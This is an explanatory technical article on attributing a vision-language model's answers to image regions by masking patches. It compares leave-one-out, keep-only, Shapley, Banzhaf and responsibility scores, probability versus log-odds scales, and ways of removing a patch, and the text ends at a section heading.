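# Attributing a vision-language model's prediction to image regions by removing and combining patches

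## Image patches, vision-language models and what an ablation measures

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input. Shown a photograph and asked "Is there a dog?", it may answer "Yes", but the answer doesn't show which part of the photograph led to it. It could have been a dog's face, a lead lying on the grass, or nothing in the picture at all. To find out, researchers remove part of the image, run the model again and record how much the output changes, a procedure called ablation. An attribution map presents the results as a picture that gives each region a number for its contribution to the prediction.

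A photograph shows two dogs and a cat on a lawn, and a vision-language model is asked, "Is there a dog?" Either dog is enough for a "Yes", so identifying which region mattered is harder than it first appears.

### From pixels to visual tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described the Vision Transformer, which most current VLMs use to process images. The network divides an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a fixed-length vector, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The patch vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, where each one can take in information from all the others. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the same layers and ends up as a summary of the whole image.

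Ablation experiments often use LLaVA-1.5, an open model from Liu, Li and colleagues' *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A small connector network turns each patch vector into a visual token, a vector that the language model accepts alongside the words of the question.

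Even after the network has mixed information across patches, each token still mostly represents its own patch. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph fed the final patch vectors of a Vision Transformer one by one into the network's classifier. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the classifier labelled the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, although the model was trained with only one label per image.

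The patch grid is more complicated in newer models. Qwen3-VL accepts images of varying size and merges each block of 2 by 2 patch vectors into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels in Qwen3-VL and 28 by 28 in Qwen2.5-VL, so the two models' attribution maps do not line up cell for cell.

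Some models also encode the same region more than once. The high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5 encodes the image in tiles and adds a smaller copy of the whole image, so blanking out a dog only in the tiles leaves it visible in the copy. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* by applying a single mask to the image before any cropping or encoding.

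### The number being explained

An ablation needs a number that can go up or down, and the two main types of VLM supply different ones.

A contrastive encoder outputs a similarity score between an image and a text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and each produces a single vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training on 400 million image-text pairs raised this score for matching pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user supplies several candidate texts, such as "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat". CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

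The similarity and the probability can give different attributions. Suppose that the photograph of the dogs and the cat has a similarity of 0.24 to the dog text and 0.23 to the cat text, and that the factor is 100. The probability of "dog" is then 0.73. If covering the cat lowers the cat similarity to 0.20 and leaves the dog similarity unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.98. A map of the dog similarity gives the cat a contribution of zero, whereas a map of the probability shows the cat as strong evidence against "dog". Both maps are correct, but they attribute different quantities. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues noted the same effect in an ordinary image classifier. Covering certain regions raised the score for "tiger cat", and they suggested that those regions might contain other, confusing classes.

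A generative VLM, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token based on the image, the question and the answer so far. For a yes/no question, the natural score is the probability of "Yes", or the difference log p("Yes") − log p("No"). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of difference, between the log probabilities of two colour names.

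The printed answer is a much coarser measure, because the probability of "Yes" can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing it. A model may also be biased towards one answer regardless of the picture. Liu and colleagues reported that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data lacked such questions. A model with that bias could still answer "Yes" after both dogs are removed.

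The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, many of which depend little on the image. Xing and colleagues give the example of LLaVA-1.5 crediting a painting to Leonardo da Vinci. Words like "was" and "by" follow from the grammar, and the later pieces of the name follow from the first, so blurring the entire image barely changes their probabilities. Their score therefore counts only the tokens whose log-probability drops by more than a set threshold under full blur.

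The same comparison shows how much an answer depends on the image, and so whether there is much for an attribution map to explain. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP has trouble telling apart, fully blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in about a quarter of cases. For Cambrian, a model with several image encoders, this happened in 3.3% of cases.

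When a model writes out some reasoning before it answers, the effect of removing image information also depends on how much it has already written. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), blocking access to the image caused no observed loss once the text already written was enough to determine the answer. Swapping in the stored image information from a different picture changed answers if done before the relevant attribute appeared in the text, but had no observed effect if done afterwards. If a model writes "Two dogs are lying on the lawn, so yes", the word to score is probably "dogs", because the model can rely on its own sentence by the time it reaches "yes".

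### The same tokens under different questions

The wording of the question alters the attribution even when the ablation stays the same. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, used photographs that each contained one small instance of a target object. To rule out answers based on context alone, they kept only images in which LLaVA-1.5 identified the object but failed to once noise covered it. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token and counted how many correct identifications became wrong.

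| Tokens replaced (average number) | "Describe the image" | "Is there a [object] in this image?" | Open question, such as "What is on the bed?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own tokens (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same plus a ring of neighbours (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The open questions used a separate, hand-picked set of 100 images, so the first two columns give the cleaner comparison. Removing an object's tokens hurt unprompted descriptions about twice as much as yes/no answers. One explanation is that confirming an object already named in the question takes less visual evidence than naming it unaided. A bias towards answering "yes" would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The increase from the first row to the second suggests that information about an object spreads to neighbouring tokens,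 as expected after self-attention. The number of tokens removed cannot explain this increase, since removing 40 random tokens made almost no difference.

Each word or phrase in an answer can have its own map. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, shows this with a photograph that the model Gemma 4 described as a teal Volkswagen Beetle in front of a yellow wall with two brown wooden doors. The tutorial divides the picture into 14 segments, ablates them in turn, and draws one heatmap for "Volkswagen Beetle" and another for "two brown wooden doors". Which parts of the image the model relied on therefore depends on both the question and the word being explained.

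### Removing a region, or keeping only that region

Every ablation replaces what it removes with something else, such as black pixels, blur or an average vector, and the choice of replacement affects the result. The experimenter must also choose which regions to remove.

A region is necessary for a prediction if removing only that region lowers the score. The size of the decrease is the leave-one-out drop. A region is sufficient if the score stays high when everything else is removed, and the score with only that region left is the keep-only score.

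The two can disagree completely. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 when both dogs are visible, 0.90 when one is, and 0.10 when neither is, regardless of whether the cat and the lawn are visible. Removing either dog alone lowers the score by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.85, and either dog on its own is enough for a score of 0.90. Removing one dog at a time therefore understates how much the dogs matter. If the question were "Are there two dogs?", the pattern should reverse, with each dog necessary and neither sufficient.

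Du and colleagues found such redundancy inside a model. In the DeepStack design, visual information enters the language model at its input and again at deeper layers. On questions about object attributes, the original DeepStack model scored 79.5% with both entries intact and at least 76% with either one zeroed. Judged by removal alone, neither entry looks important. They then recoloured an object in only one entry, so that the two disagreed. Recolouring it at the deeper layers changed 63% of answers about the object, while recolouring it at the input changed 5%. A part of the model can therefore show only a small leave-one-out drop even though it often determines the answer when the evidence conflicts.

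Qwen3-VL adopted the same design and adds visual features at its first three language-model layers. If an experimenter replaces the visual tokens only at the input, information about a dog in the image can still reach the model through those layers. Removing that information requires replacing the features at the input and at all three layers, or masking the pixels before encoding.

### Early occlusion experiments

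These methods come from work on image classifiers that predate VLMs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) replaced the single square with thousands of random masks, each hiding many parts of the image at once, and scored each pixel by the average output over the masks that left it visible. They also applied the method to a captioning model and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" from one caption.

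### Deletion curves, insertion curves and the pointing game

Petsiuk and colleagues also defined two widely used measures of how well a map reflects what the model depends on. The deletion curve plots the model's score against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with those the map ranks most important. If the map is good, the score falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. *DEX-AR* (2026) links deletion to necessity and insertion to sufficiency.

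With the imaginary model from above, and four regions that count as equal steps, three different rankings give these areas:

| Order of importance in the map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, dog, cat, lawn | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Dog, cat, lawn, dog | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cat, lawn, dog, dog | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The map that misses the second dog does almost as well on insertion as the best map, because one dog is enough to raise the score. It does almost as badly on deletion as the worst map, because the missed dog keeps the score high until the last step. Reporting only one of the two curves can therefore be misleading for scenes with duplicate objects.

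Recent work on generative VLMs follows the same scheme with small changes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs the regions behind the ranked visual tokens in at most 20 steps, and the model re-encodes the image after each step. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the log-likelihood of the model's own answer, using a blank image and the original as reference points, and reports it after changes to 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. *DEX-AR* reverses its deletion score so that higher is better. Areas from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, but methods tested in the same set-up can differ widely. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, Xing and colleagues obtained a deletion area of 0.37 and an insertion area of 0.81 with their own method, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for Grad-CAM, which builds its map from gradients inside the network.

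The pointing game compares the map with human annotations instead. Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). They took the highest point of a map for a named category and counted a hit if it fell on any annotated instance of that category, with a margin of 15 pixels. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, averaged over categories. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the VOC07 photographs, where large central objects are common, and 27.7% on the more crowded COCO images. Their best method reached 85.1% and 53.8%.

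A hit shows that the map's peak landed on the right kind of object, but not which of the two dogs the model relied on, since a peak on either one counts. Petsiuk and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, in which case a map that correctly highlights the road loses points.

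## Theory: what different scores report from the same masked images

An ablation experiment on one photograph produces a table with a row for each masked version of the image, giving the model's score for that version. The commonly used ablation scores, including the leave-one-out drop, the deletion curve and the insertion curve, all come from this table. They differ in which rows they use and how they combine them.

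*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, breaks each one down into three choices: how to remove a region, which model output to record, and how to summarise the results. With the same photograph, masks and output, changing the summary can change a dog's value from 0 to 1.

### The scoring formulas

Let D be the set of all regions in the image and d their number. For any subset S of D, v(S) is the model's score when the regions in S are visible and replacement content covers the rest. The question, the recorded output and the replacement content stay fixed. There are 2ᵈ subsets, so an image with two dogs as its regions has four, and one divided into the 576 patches of LLaVA-1.5 has more than 10¹⁷³.

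Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) define such a function for CLIP and similar encoders in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*. They mask the text as well as the image, so a set can contain both words and patches. The calculations here leave the text unmasked.

In this notation, the leave-one-out drop of a region i becomes:

Leave-one-out drop of i = v(D) − v(D without i)

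The keep-only score is v(i). Subtracting v(∅), the score of a fully covered image, gives the change that the region makes on its own:

Keep-only gain of i = v(i) − v(∅)

Each of these formulas tests region i against a single background, with either everything else visible or nothing else. The Shapley value also covers the backgrounds in between. Imagine uncovering the image one region at a time in random order. When region i appears, the score changes by v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set of regions already uncovered. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

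Shapley value of i = Σ s!(d − 1 − s)!/d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In any one order, the changes add up to v(D) − v(∅), so the Shapley values of all the regions do too.

The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of power in voting, replaces the random order with independent coin tosses. Each of the other regions is visible with probability p, and the value is the expected change from adding i:

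Banzhaf value of i = Σ pˢ(1 − p)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ˢ × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The original version has p = 1/2, which gives every set equal weight. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) studied the general version in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* and showed that averaging it over all p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. The definition in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) also allows p to be exactly 0 or 1. The formula reduces to the leave-one-out drop at p = 1, where everything else is visible, and to the keep-only gain at p = 0, where nothing else is. All four scores are therefore averages of the same kind of change, but they differ in how much of the rest of the image is visible.

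An interaction measures whether the effects of two regions add up. With everything else covered, it is:

Interaction of A and B = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The interaction is the change that A makes with B visible, v(AB) − v(B), minus the change that A makes with B covered, v(A) − v(∅). For images with more than two regions, this difference can be averaged over different sets of other visible regions, an idea Marichal and Mathonet credit to Owen.

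### Two dogs under three rules

Take the photograph of two dogs, A and B, with a cat and a lawn. Suppose that the score runs from 0 to 1 and that covering the cat or the lawn never changes it. Those two regions then have a value of zero under every formula above, and they don't affect the values of the dogs. Three different rules could give the full photograph a score of 1:

| | Either dog is enough | The model needs both dogs | Each dog adds half |
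|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) and v(B) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| v(AB) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out drop of each dog | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Keep-only score of each dog | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each dog | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value of each dog | 1 − p | p | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If either dog is enough, the dog that appears first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. If the model needs both, the dog that appears last raises the score by 1, so each dog's Shapley value is again 1/2.

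A Shapley map therefore assigns 1/2 to each dog under all three rules, and so does an ordinary Banzhaf map with p = 1/2. But covering dog A distinguishes the rules, because the score stays at 1 under the first, falls to 0 under the second and falls to 1/2 under the third.

Moving p away from 1/2 separates these particular rules. At p = 0.8, their Banzhaf values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. However, a value of 0.2 for each dog would also fit a model in which each dog adds 0.2 and the full photograph scores only 0.4. The map has two numbers, one per dog, but the table behind it has four, so different tables will produce the same map whatever the value of p.

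RISE scores a region by averaging the model's score over the masks that leave that region visible. If either dog is enough and p is 1/2, each dog gets 1, but the lawn gets 3/4 because at least one dog is visible in three-quarters of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* points out that the Banzhaf value is this same average minus the average over masks that cover the region. The subtraction reduces the lawn's value to zero.

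Interactions supply the information that single-region maps lack. Baniecki and colleagues fit a model's scores with one coefficient for each region and one for each pair. They prove that a region's Banzhaf value in this fit is its own coefficient plus p times the sum of its pair coefficients. If either dog is enough, a dog's own coefficient is 1 and the pair's is −1, which gives 1 − p, as in the table. The coefficients can't be recovered from a region's Banzhaf value, since many combinations of them give the same value. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 25,425 for a version of CLIP with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens.

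An option that takes less computation is to report both the leave-one-out drop and the keep-only gain. With two dogs, the drop minus the gain equals the interaction. With more regions, a difference between the two shows that a region interacts with at least one other region, but not which one.

Researchers who study the internal components of language models have reached the same conclusion about combining removal with its opposite. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares two components joined by an AND with two joined by an OR. Disabling either component breaks an AND but leaves an OR working. Restoring either one in a disabled model repairs an OR but not an AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER, in which each component contributes a share and both tests detect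 it. The three types correspond to the three rules for the dogs. Most methods that Chen and colleagues reviewed relied on removal alone, so they could not recover ORs completely.

Describing a prediction on a real image takes more than one AND or OR. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier's decision as a list of alternative combinations of patches. A combination is listed if it is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it keeps at least 90% of the original confidence and no smaller part of it does. If either dog is enough, the list contains {A} and {B}. If the model needs both, the list contains only {A, B}. The half-each rule gives the same list, because one dog's half falls short of 90%. The list therefore reveals duplicate evidence, but does not distinguish a model that needs both dogs from one that adds their contributions.

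### Degrees of responsibility

Another way to deal with duplicates is to count how many changes it would take before one region became decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote is decisive. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is. They define:

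Degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome depends on the factor. Each winning voter has a responsibility of 1 in the close election and 1/6 in the landslide. A factor that isn't a cause of the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

For an image, the outcome is the model's answer and the changes are covered regions. If either dog is enough, covering A makes a difference only once B is covered, so k = 1 and each dog's responsibility is 1/2. If the model needs both dogs, k = 0 and each dog's responsibility is 1. Under the half-each rule, the result depends on the score above which the model answers "Yes", because responsibility applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't. With a cut-off of 0.4, one dog is enough and each has a responsibility of 1/2, while with a cut-off of 0.6 the model needs both and each has a responsibility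 of 1.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) defines a newer score, the "sufficient responsibility" of a pixel, as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains that pixel. Applied to whole dogs instead of pixels, this gives each dog 1 if either is enough and 1/2 if both are needed. The newer score starts from a blank image and counts what one has to uncover, while the older responsibility score starts from the full image and counts what one has to cover. Anyone reading a responsibility map therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

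### From two dogs to n dogs

Now suppose the photograph contains n dogs and any one of them is enough for a score of 1. Each dog's leave-one-out drop is still 0 and its keep-only score is still 1. When the dogs are uncovered in random order, only the first one changes the score. Each dog comes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n. Its Banzhaf value is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all n − 1 other dogs are covered, because only then does uncovering it change the score. Its degree of responsibility is 1/n, because the experimenter has to cover the n − 1 other dogs before the score depends on it.

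| Number of dogs | Shapley value and responsibility | Banzhaf value, p = 0.2 | Banzhaf value, p = 0.5 | Banzhaf value, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 0.0000005 |

With ten dogs and half of the image visible, each dog gets a value of about 0.002, even though the dogs together determine the answer completely. Anyone who estimates these values from random masks would have trouble distinguishing a dog's value from the lawn's.

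This makes p difficult to choose. Baniecki and colleagues note that an image with most of its patches masked is unlike anything the encoder was trained on, and that a p above 0.5 gives more weight to images with most patches visible. In a scene full of duplicates, however, a high p means another dog is nearly always visible, which pushes every dog's value towards zero. A low p keeps the values up but relies on heavily masked images. The Shapley value averages over all values of p, which removes the need to choose one but still includes the heavily masked images.

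If the model needs all n dogs, the Shapley value is again 1/n, while the Banzhaf value is pⁿ⁻¹ and the degree of responsibility is 1. The Shapley value therefore shows that the dogs share credit equally, but not whether they can substitute for one another or are all required.

Pairwise interactions can also depend on the rest of the scene. Suppose the question is "Are there at least two dogs?" and the photograph contains three. With dog C covered, the model answers yes only if both A and B are visible, so their interaction is +1. With C visible, either A or B is enough, so the interaction is −1. If C is visible with probability p, the average interaction is 1 − 2p, a result that Marichal and Mathonet derive for a majority vote among three people. At p = 1/2 the average is zero, although A and B interact whether or not C is covered. An average interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that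 two regions act independently when other regions also affect the answer.

The values also depend on how the experimenter divides the image into regions. Suppose an image shows three dogs, any one of which is enough for the prediction, and a segmentation tool joins two overlapping dogs into one region. Those two dogs have a combined Shapley value of 2/3 as separate regions but 1/2 as one region, the same as the remaining dog. The ordinary Banzhaf value has a property called 2-efficiency, which means that merging two regions preserves their total, here 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But the remaining dog's value still doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, although neither that dog nor the model has changed.

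### Probability or log-odds

The calculations so far took the score as given. For a yes/no question, though, the experimenter can record either the probability of "Yes" or its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". Suppose that a model starts at log-odds of −3 and adds 4 for each visible dog:

| Dogs visible | Log-odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" |
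|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0.047 |
| One | 1 | 0.731 |
| Two | 5 | 0.993 |

In log-odds, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + (−3) = 0, so the two dogs act independently. In probability, the same model and masks give 0.993 − 0.731 − 0.731 + 0.047, or about −0.42, which looks like substantial duplication. The interaction is negative because a probability can't exceed 1, and one dog already raises it most of the way to 1.

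*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the same problem inside neural networks. If two neurons can each push a third close to the upper plateau of a logistic curve, removing just one has little effect, and a search that tests neurons one at a time may miss both.

The probability scale can also produce the opposite result. If the starting point is −7 instead of −3, and each dog still adds 4, the probabilities are 0.001 with neither dog, 0.047 with one and 0.731 with both. The interaction is then about +0.64, as if the prediction required both dogs. The sign reversed because the starting point changed, even though the dogs combine in the same way.

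Some conclusions hold on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. The interaction is negative if one dog gives exactly the same score as two, and positive if one dog gives exactly the same score as none and two give a higher one. When the score with one dog lies strictly between the other two, some order-preserving scale makes the interaction zero, such as one that assigns 0 to no dogs, 1 to one dog and 2 to both. A claim that two objects are redundant therefore needs to state the scale, except in the first two cases.

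Calculating the interaction in both probability and log-odds helps show whether a finding depends on probability being capped at 1. The imaginary model in the first section gave "Yes" a probability of 0.95 with both dogs, 0.90 with one and 0.10 with none. Its interaction is −0.75 in probability and about −3.6 in log-odds. Both values are negative, so the dogs look redundant on either scale and the finding doesn't depend on the cap.

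The scale matters just as much when an experimenter compares removal with restoration. In the example that starts at −3, covering one of two dogs lowers the probability by 0.26, and uncovering one dog in a blank image raises it by 0.68. With a cut-off of 0.5, the dogs would count as important only in the restoration test, and the experimenter would classify them as an OR. On the log-odds scale, both changes are 4, so the correct label is ADDER. Chen and colleagues warn that mismatched thresholds for the two tests can cause a similar error in their own method, making ADDERs look like ANDs or ORs.

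For CLIP with two candidate texts, "dog" and "cat", the log-odds of "dog" are the difference between the two similarities multiplied by the learned factor. A log-odds map is therefore the similarity map for "dog" minus the similarity map for "cat", multiplied by that factor. A probability map has no such simple relation to the similarity maps.

### Using either dog, or using one with the other as a backup

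Even a complete and perfectly measured table does not settle which regions a model relies on in the full photograph. Suppose a model answers "Yes" when either dog is visible. It may detect both dogs and combine the results. Or it may look for dog A first and look for dog B only if A is missing, in which case it relies on A alone in the full photograph.

Let a be 1 if dog A is visible and 0 if not, and define b the same way for dog B. The model that uses either dog outputs the larger of a and b. The model with a backup outputs a + (1 − a)b, since b counts only when a is 0.

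| a | b | Uses either dog | Uses A, with B as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns are identical, so v(S) is the same for both models for every set S. Every formula in this section except the degree of responsibility depends only on v, so it gives both models the same result. The same is true of minimal sufficient sets, deletion curves, insertion curves and any other score computed only from the table.

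Smaller patches don't distinguish these models. If a is 1 whenever enough of dog A is visible for the model to detect it, and b is defined the same way for dog B, the same argument applies to masks that cover only parts of the dogs. The formula is also symmetric in A and B, so a third model, which relies on B and uses A only when it can't detect B, has the same table. A Shapley value of 1/2 for each dog is therefore compatible with a model that bases its answer for the full photograph entirely on one of them.

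Philosophers of causation call this the difference between overdetermination, where two causes are each enough and act together, and preemption, where one cause acts and prevents the other from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, this is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, this is preemption, because Billy's rock would have broken it without hers. In both cases, the bottle breaks if either or both of them throw, and stays intact if neither does.

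Chockler and Halpern analyse both versions. When the model of the situation includes only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy and Billy each have a responsibility of 1/2. When it also includes whose rock hits, Billy's throw is no longer a cause and his responsibility is 0. Suzy's rises to 1 if the analysis allows a hypothetical case in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this case may be unreasonable, and without it her responsibility is 1/2 again. Responsibility can therefore distinguish the two versions only when the model includes the steps between the throws and the result.

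Masked images provide no information of that kind. Chockler and colleagues treat an image classifier as a single opaque step from mask to answer, which suits a method that has no access to the model's internals. In that representation, either dog is enough and nothing records which one the model used. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) describes a programming language for causal diagrams and points out that two functions with the same outputs need not have the same causes. In its example, one neuron causes another to fire, but the second would still fire if the first were switched off, because a third neuron takes over.

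An experiment inside the model could separate the two cases. The experimenter runs the model on the full photograph and records the activity of the internal components that respond to dog B, then covers dog A while holding those components at their recorded values. If the model uses both dogs, the components for B were already active and the answer stays "Yes". If B is only a backup, they were contributing nothing, and holding them at their recorded values changes the answer. The experiment requires access to the model's activations and knowledge of which components respond to B.

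Backups of this kind occur in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads (components that move information between words) that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do the job. According to one study they cite, the replacement heads restore about 70% of the lost effect. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination. These findings concern components that process text, and they don't establish how often a VLM treats one object in a photograph as a backup for another. But they make it unsafe to assume that a symmetric table means the model uses both dogs equally.

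If dog B is an imperfect backup that replaces only 70% of the effect of dog A, then v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0.7 and v(AB) = 1. Covering A lowers the score by 0.3, covering B doesn't change it, and the Shapley values are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. A model that always examines both dogs and keeps the higher of two detection scores, 1 for A and 0.7 for B, would produce the same results, so they don't establish that the model looks at A first. Dog B might score lower because it is smaller or partly hidden. The unequal values show that A provides stronger evidence than B when each is the only dog visible, but they don't show whether the model used B when both were visible.

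## Comparisons of ways to remove a patch

The calculations above treated a covered region as absent, but the image must still have pixels there. If an experimenter puts a black rectangle over dog A, the model receives a picture of another dog, a cat, a lawn and a black rectangle. Blurring dog A or painting grass over it may produce a different score, which would change every attribution value based on that score.

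The 26 explanation methods in *Explaining by Removing* differ in how they remove information. Besides altering the pixels, an experimenter using a transformer can delete a patch after the model has divided up the image, or stop the rest of the network from using that patch.

### Replacing the pixels

The simplest method fills the region with one colour, usually black, white, grey or the average colour of a dataset. The fill removes everything inside the region but adds a flat shape with sharp edges. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes such grey or black areas as artificial information that the model has to interpret along with the rest of the image.

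The shape of the fill matters as well as its colour. A black patch with the exact outline of a dog still looks like a dog, while a rectangle hides the outline but may also cover part of the animal beside it. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, compared both with a third option, a rectangle that leaves neighbouring objects visible. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object needed to answer it. Goldshmidt then masked objects in different combinations, estimated their Shapley values from the changes in the model's answer, and checked how often the named object came first:

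| Model | Exact outline | Rectangle | Rectangle that spares neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

The plain rectangle changed the answers most in all four models, yet it was the worst at identifying the named object in three of them. A mask can change the answers more because it covers more of the scene. However, the percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o's choice of object, and the model under test may have relied on something else.

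Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It adds no hard edges, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls blurring and painting in a background good candidates for erasing information. But blur removes only fine detail. Jain, Salman and colleagues blurred whole photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) and could still roughly make out what many of them showed. A blurred brown dog on a green lawn is still a brown shape on a green background, which may be enough for the model to make the same prediction.

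This limits what a blur experiment can show about a VLM. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) locates the object named in a question, blurs it and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token move:

Visual Sensitivity Index = KL(output for the original image ‖ output for the blurred image)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A low index may mean that the model ignored the object, that the blurred shape was enough for the model to answer, or that it got the answer from a second dog elsewhere in the picture.

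Random noise destroys the colour and rough shape that blur preserves, but it adds a texture that ordinary photographs don't have. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared noise with all-black and all-white images in Qwen3-VL-4B. The experiment ran the model on one of these images while copying in the activations from the original photograph at the text positions. On recognition tasks, the model answered correctly 81.9% of the time with noise and 91.7% with either black or white. On questions about relations and locations, accuracy with the three fills differed by no more than about one percentage point. The paper concludes that its result is robust to the choice of fill. The overall pattern does hold, but a gap of about ten points on recognition is too large to ignore when comparing regions with similar scores.

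Inpainting uses a second network to fill the region with a plausible background, such as more lawn. The result looks like an ordinary photograph, so this method comes closest to showing what the model would have answered if the dog had not been there. But inpainting can leave the dog's shadow or lead behind, or add something that was not in the original image.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used inpainting to check that their models were responding to the objects themselves. They kept a photograph only if the model identified the object in the original but not in the inpainted copy. Of 6,403 objects, 2,248 passed this test in all three models. The rest included objects that a model had missed in the original, so their number doesn't show how often the background alone was enough to identify the object.

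Even perfect removal may leave the answer unchanged. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs familiar objects with an expected part edited out, and the models tended to report the part as present. The wording of the question can also reveal the object. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked part of a picture and asked, "What type of container is shown hanging from the fishing hook?" Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 90B Vision described content that was no longer visible. Asking the same question about a blank image shows how much of the answer comes from the wording alone.

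### Missingness bias

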